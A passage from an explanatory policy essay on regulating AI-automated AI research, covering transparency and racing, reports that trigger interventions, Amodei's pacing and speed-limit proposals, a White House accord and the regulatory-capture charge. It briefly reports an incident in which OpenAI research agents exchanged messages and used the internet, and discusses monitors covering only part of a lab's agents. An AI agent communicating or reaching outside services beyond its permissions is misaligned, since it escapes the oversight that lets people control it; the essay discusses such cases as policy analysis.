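| 3% or more | Yes, however long models stay hidden |

At a risk of 2.1%, a six-month delay like GPT-4's would make pacing impossible, but monthly reports from an embedded evaluator could make it possible again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators like METR could play this role. But racing is also a stable outcome at every delay in this version of the model, so transparency allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

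Both models leave out the main way information could feed a race, which is that a real report might reveal a method worth copying. Firms in the models learn only how far their rivals have got. News of a lead could also speed up the labs behind it. Even in the second model's cooperative outcome, a firm that falls behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and restraint depends on the leader being willing to wait.

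This research makes it harder to decide who should receive the reports. Confidential reports to a regulator can't reassure a competitor, and neither can totals. If labs agreed to a common pace, the regulator or an auditor could announce whether each lab had kept to it without describing any methods. Before such an agreement, up-to-date public rankings of research speed might give labs something else to compete over.

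### How a report could lead to an intervention

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They do not say which evidence should trigger which measure, but their indicators match their proposed interventions fairly well.

A report on oversight could lead to a safety requirement. If a lab disclosed that its monitors covered only 70% of its research agents, the law could bar it from giving agents wider permissions until the monitors covered nearly all the agents. The lab could continue its other work in the meantime.

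A report on the pace of progress could trigger a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. In the September paper's example of an intelligence explosion, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. A legal limit of one doubling every three months would have no effect for almost eight months after full automation, and would then hold the pace steady. Nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17.

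An incident report could lead an authority to pause a single workload. When OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet, an authority able to do this could have stopped those runs without stopping the company's other research. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing such options with data center operators. An operator can cut power to a machine, but would probably need the lab's help to identify which machines were running the dangerous experiment.

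A government could make these responses automatic or leave them to officials. If a limit were automatic, labs would have a strong reason to manipulate the figure that triggers it. Letting officials decide reduces that problem but makes favoritism easier. One solution would be for the figure to trigger an audit automatically, then give officials a few days to decide what to do and publish their reasons.

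Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government "slow R&D at all but a favored company." The law wouldn't have to name the company, because officials could approve one lab's safety measures in three days and take 60 days to approve everyone else's. Published criteria, equal deadlines and quick court appeals would make this harder, though a court might hesitate to overrule officials who said a model was dangerous. The export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June show that officials may also use powers written for another purpose.

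### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei's proposals go further than the September paper and are more specific about enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

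According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, labs would have to assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins. They would also disclose serious incidents, sharing the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would check models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators modeled on bank examiners would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.

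The government could also block an internal training run. Amodei would rather base that decision on what a model can do than on how much compute a lab uses, so a lab could train more capable models if its safeguards kept pace. Parekh calls the combination close to a license to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

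The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

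A fixed wait would limit acceleration by keeping Ord's generation time from shrinking toward zero. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, each building the next, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. But a lab could keep using its previous model during the wait, or improve a model in many small steps and claim that none produced a new one. Enforcing the rule would require knowing which model was doing which research, so it would depend heavily on reports and embedded evaluators.

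Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Two weeks is very short for a safety measure, but more useful as a trial of whether a lab can keep a new model out of its own research.

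OpenAI published its own plan the same day, proposing shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh notes that the plan includes no government role and no enforcement.

### The Trump administration's response

On September 29, the day after the September paper came out, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

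The accord overlaps with the paper because it includes outside audits as well as internal ones. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. But the accord is a promise, and a company can't be penalized for breaking it the way it could be for breaking a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

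Trump also rejected global control of AI in September. The United States is therefore unlikely to accept an international body with power over its labs while he is president, so foreign labs would probably remain outside any American reporting system. But his administration has arranged an incident-reporting hotline with China, similar to one of the confidence-building measures in the September paper.

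Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to make legislation more likely, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse the leading labs of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect them from competition. In June, Axios predicted that Amodei's policy framework would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before.

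There is a serious case that AI regulation could protect Anthropic from competition. The US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). An agency that could block training runs would have similar control over who may compete at the frontier. Anthropic also has a strong financial motive to limit competition. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

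The costs would fall unevenly too. If an embedded audit cost $4 million a year, it would take less than 0.01% of the revenue of a lab earning $50 billion, but a fifth of a startup's $20 million budget. Established labs could also shape the indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI already measure their own automation, so a standard based on their methods would cost them little but might not suit other labs.

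A growth limit could protect the leading labs even if officials applied it fairly. If every lab may improve its software by the same percentage each quarter, a lab that starts 20% behind stays 20% behind. Four of the September paper's 22 authors, including Pachocki and Clark, are listed under OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, so they have an interest in the outcome.

The charge applies much more to some measures than to others. A duty to report doesn't stop anyone from entering the market, and Chan and colleagues would put the stronger duties on the most capable companies, which include the lab authors' own employers. Those companies would have to reveal information they now work hard to keep secret. The power to block training is far more open to capture, but the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers would still let a lab that was behind catch up if it could afford the safeguards.

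Other parts of Amodei's plan are also hard to explain as self-protection. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and Parekh reports that he doesn't think compliance should shield companies from liability. An industry seeking a lenient regulator would usually ask for the opposite on both points. But investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more.

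A lab's motive for proposing a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. Labs that wanted to slow down for safety and labs that wanted to restrain competitors would both ask for rules that bind everyone, so we can't tell them apart by the request alone. It helps more to know whether small firms are exempt, who chooses the indicators, and whether a rejected company can appeal. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Legislators could therefore take technical evidence from the labs but have people who don't work for the labs draft the rules and choose the thresholds.
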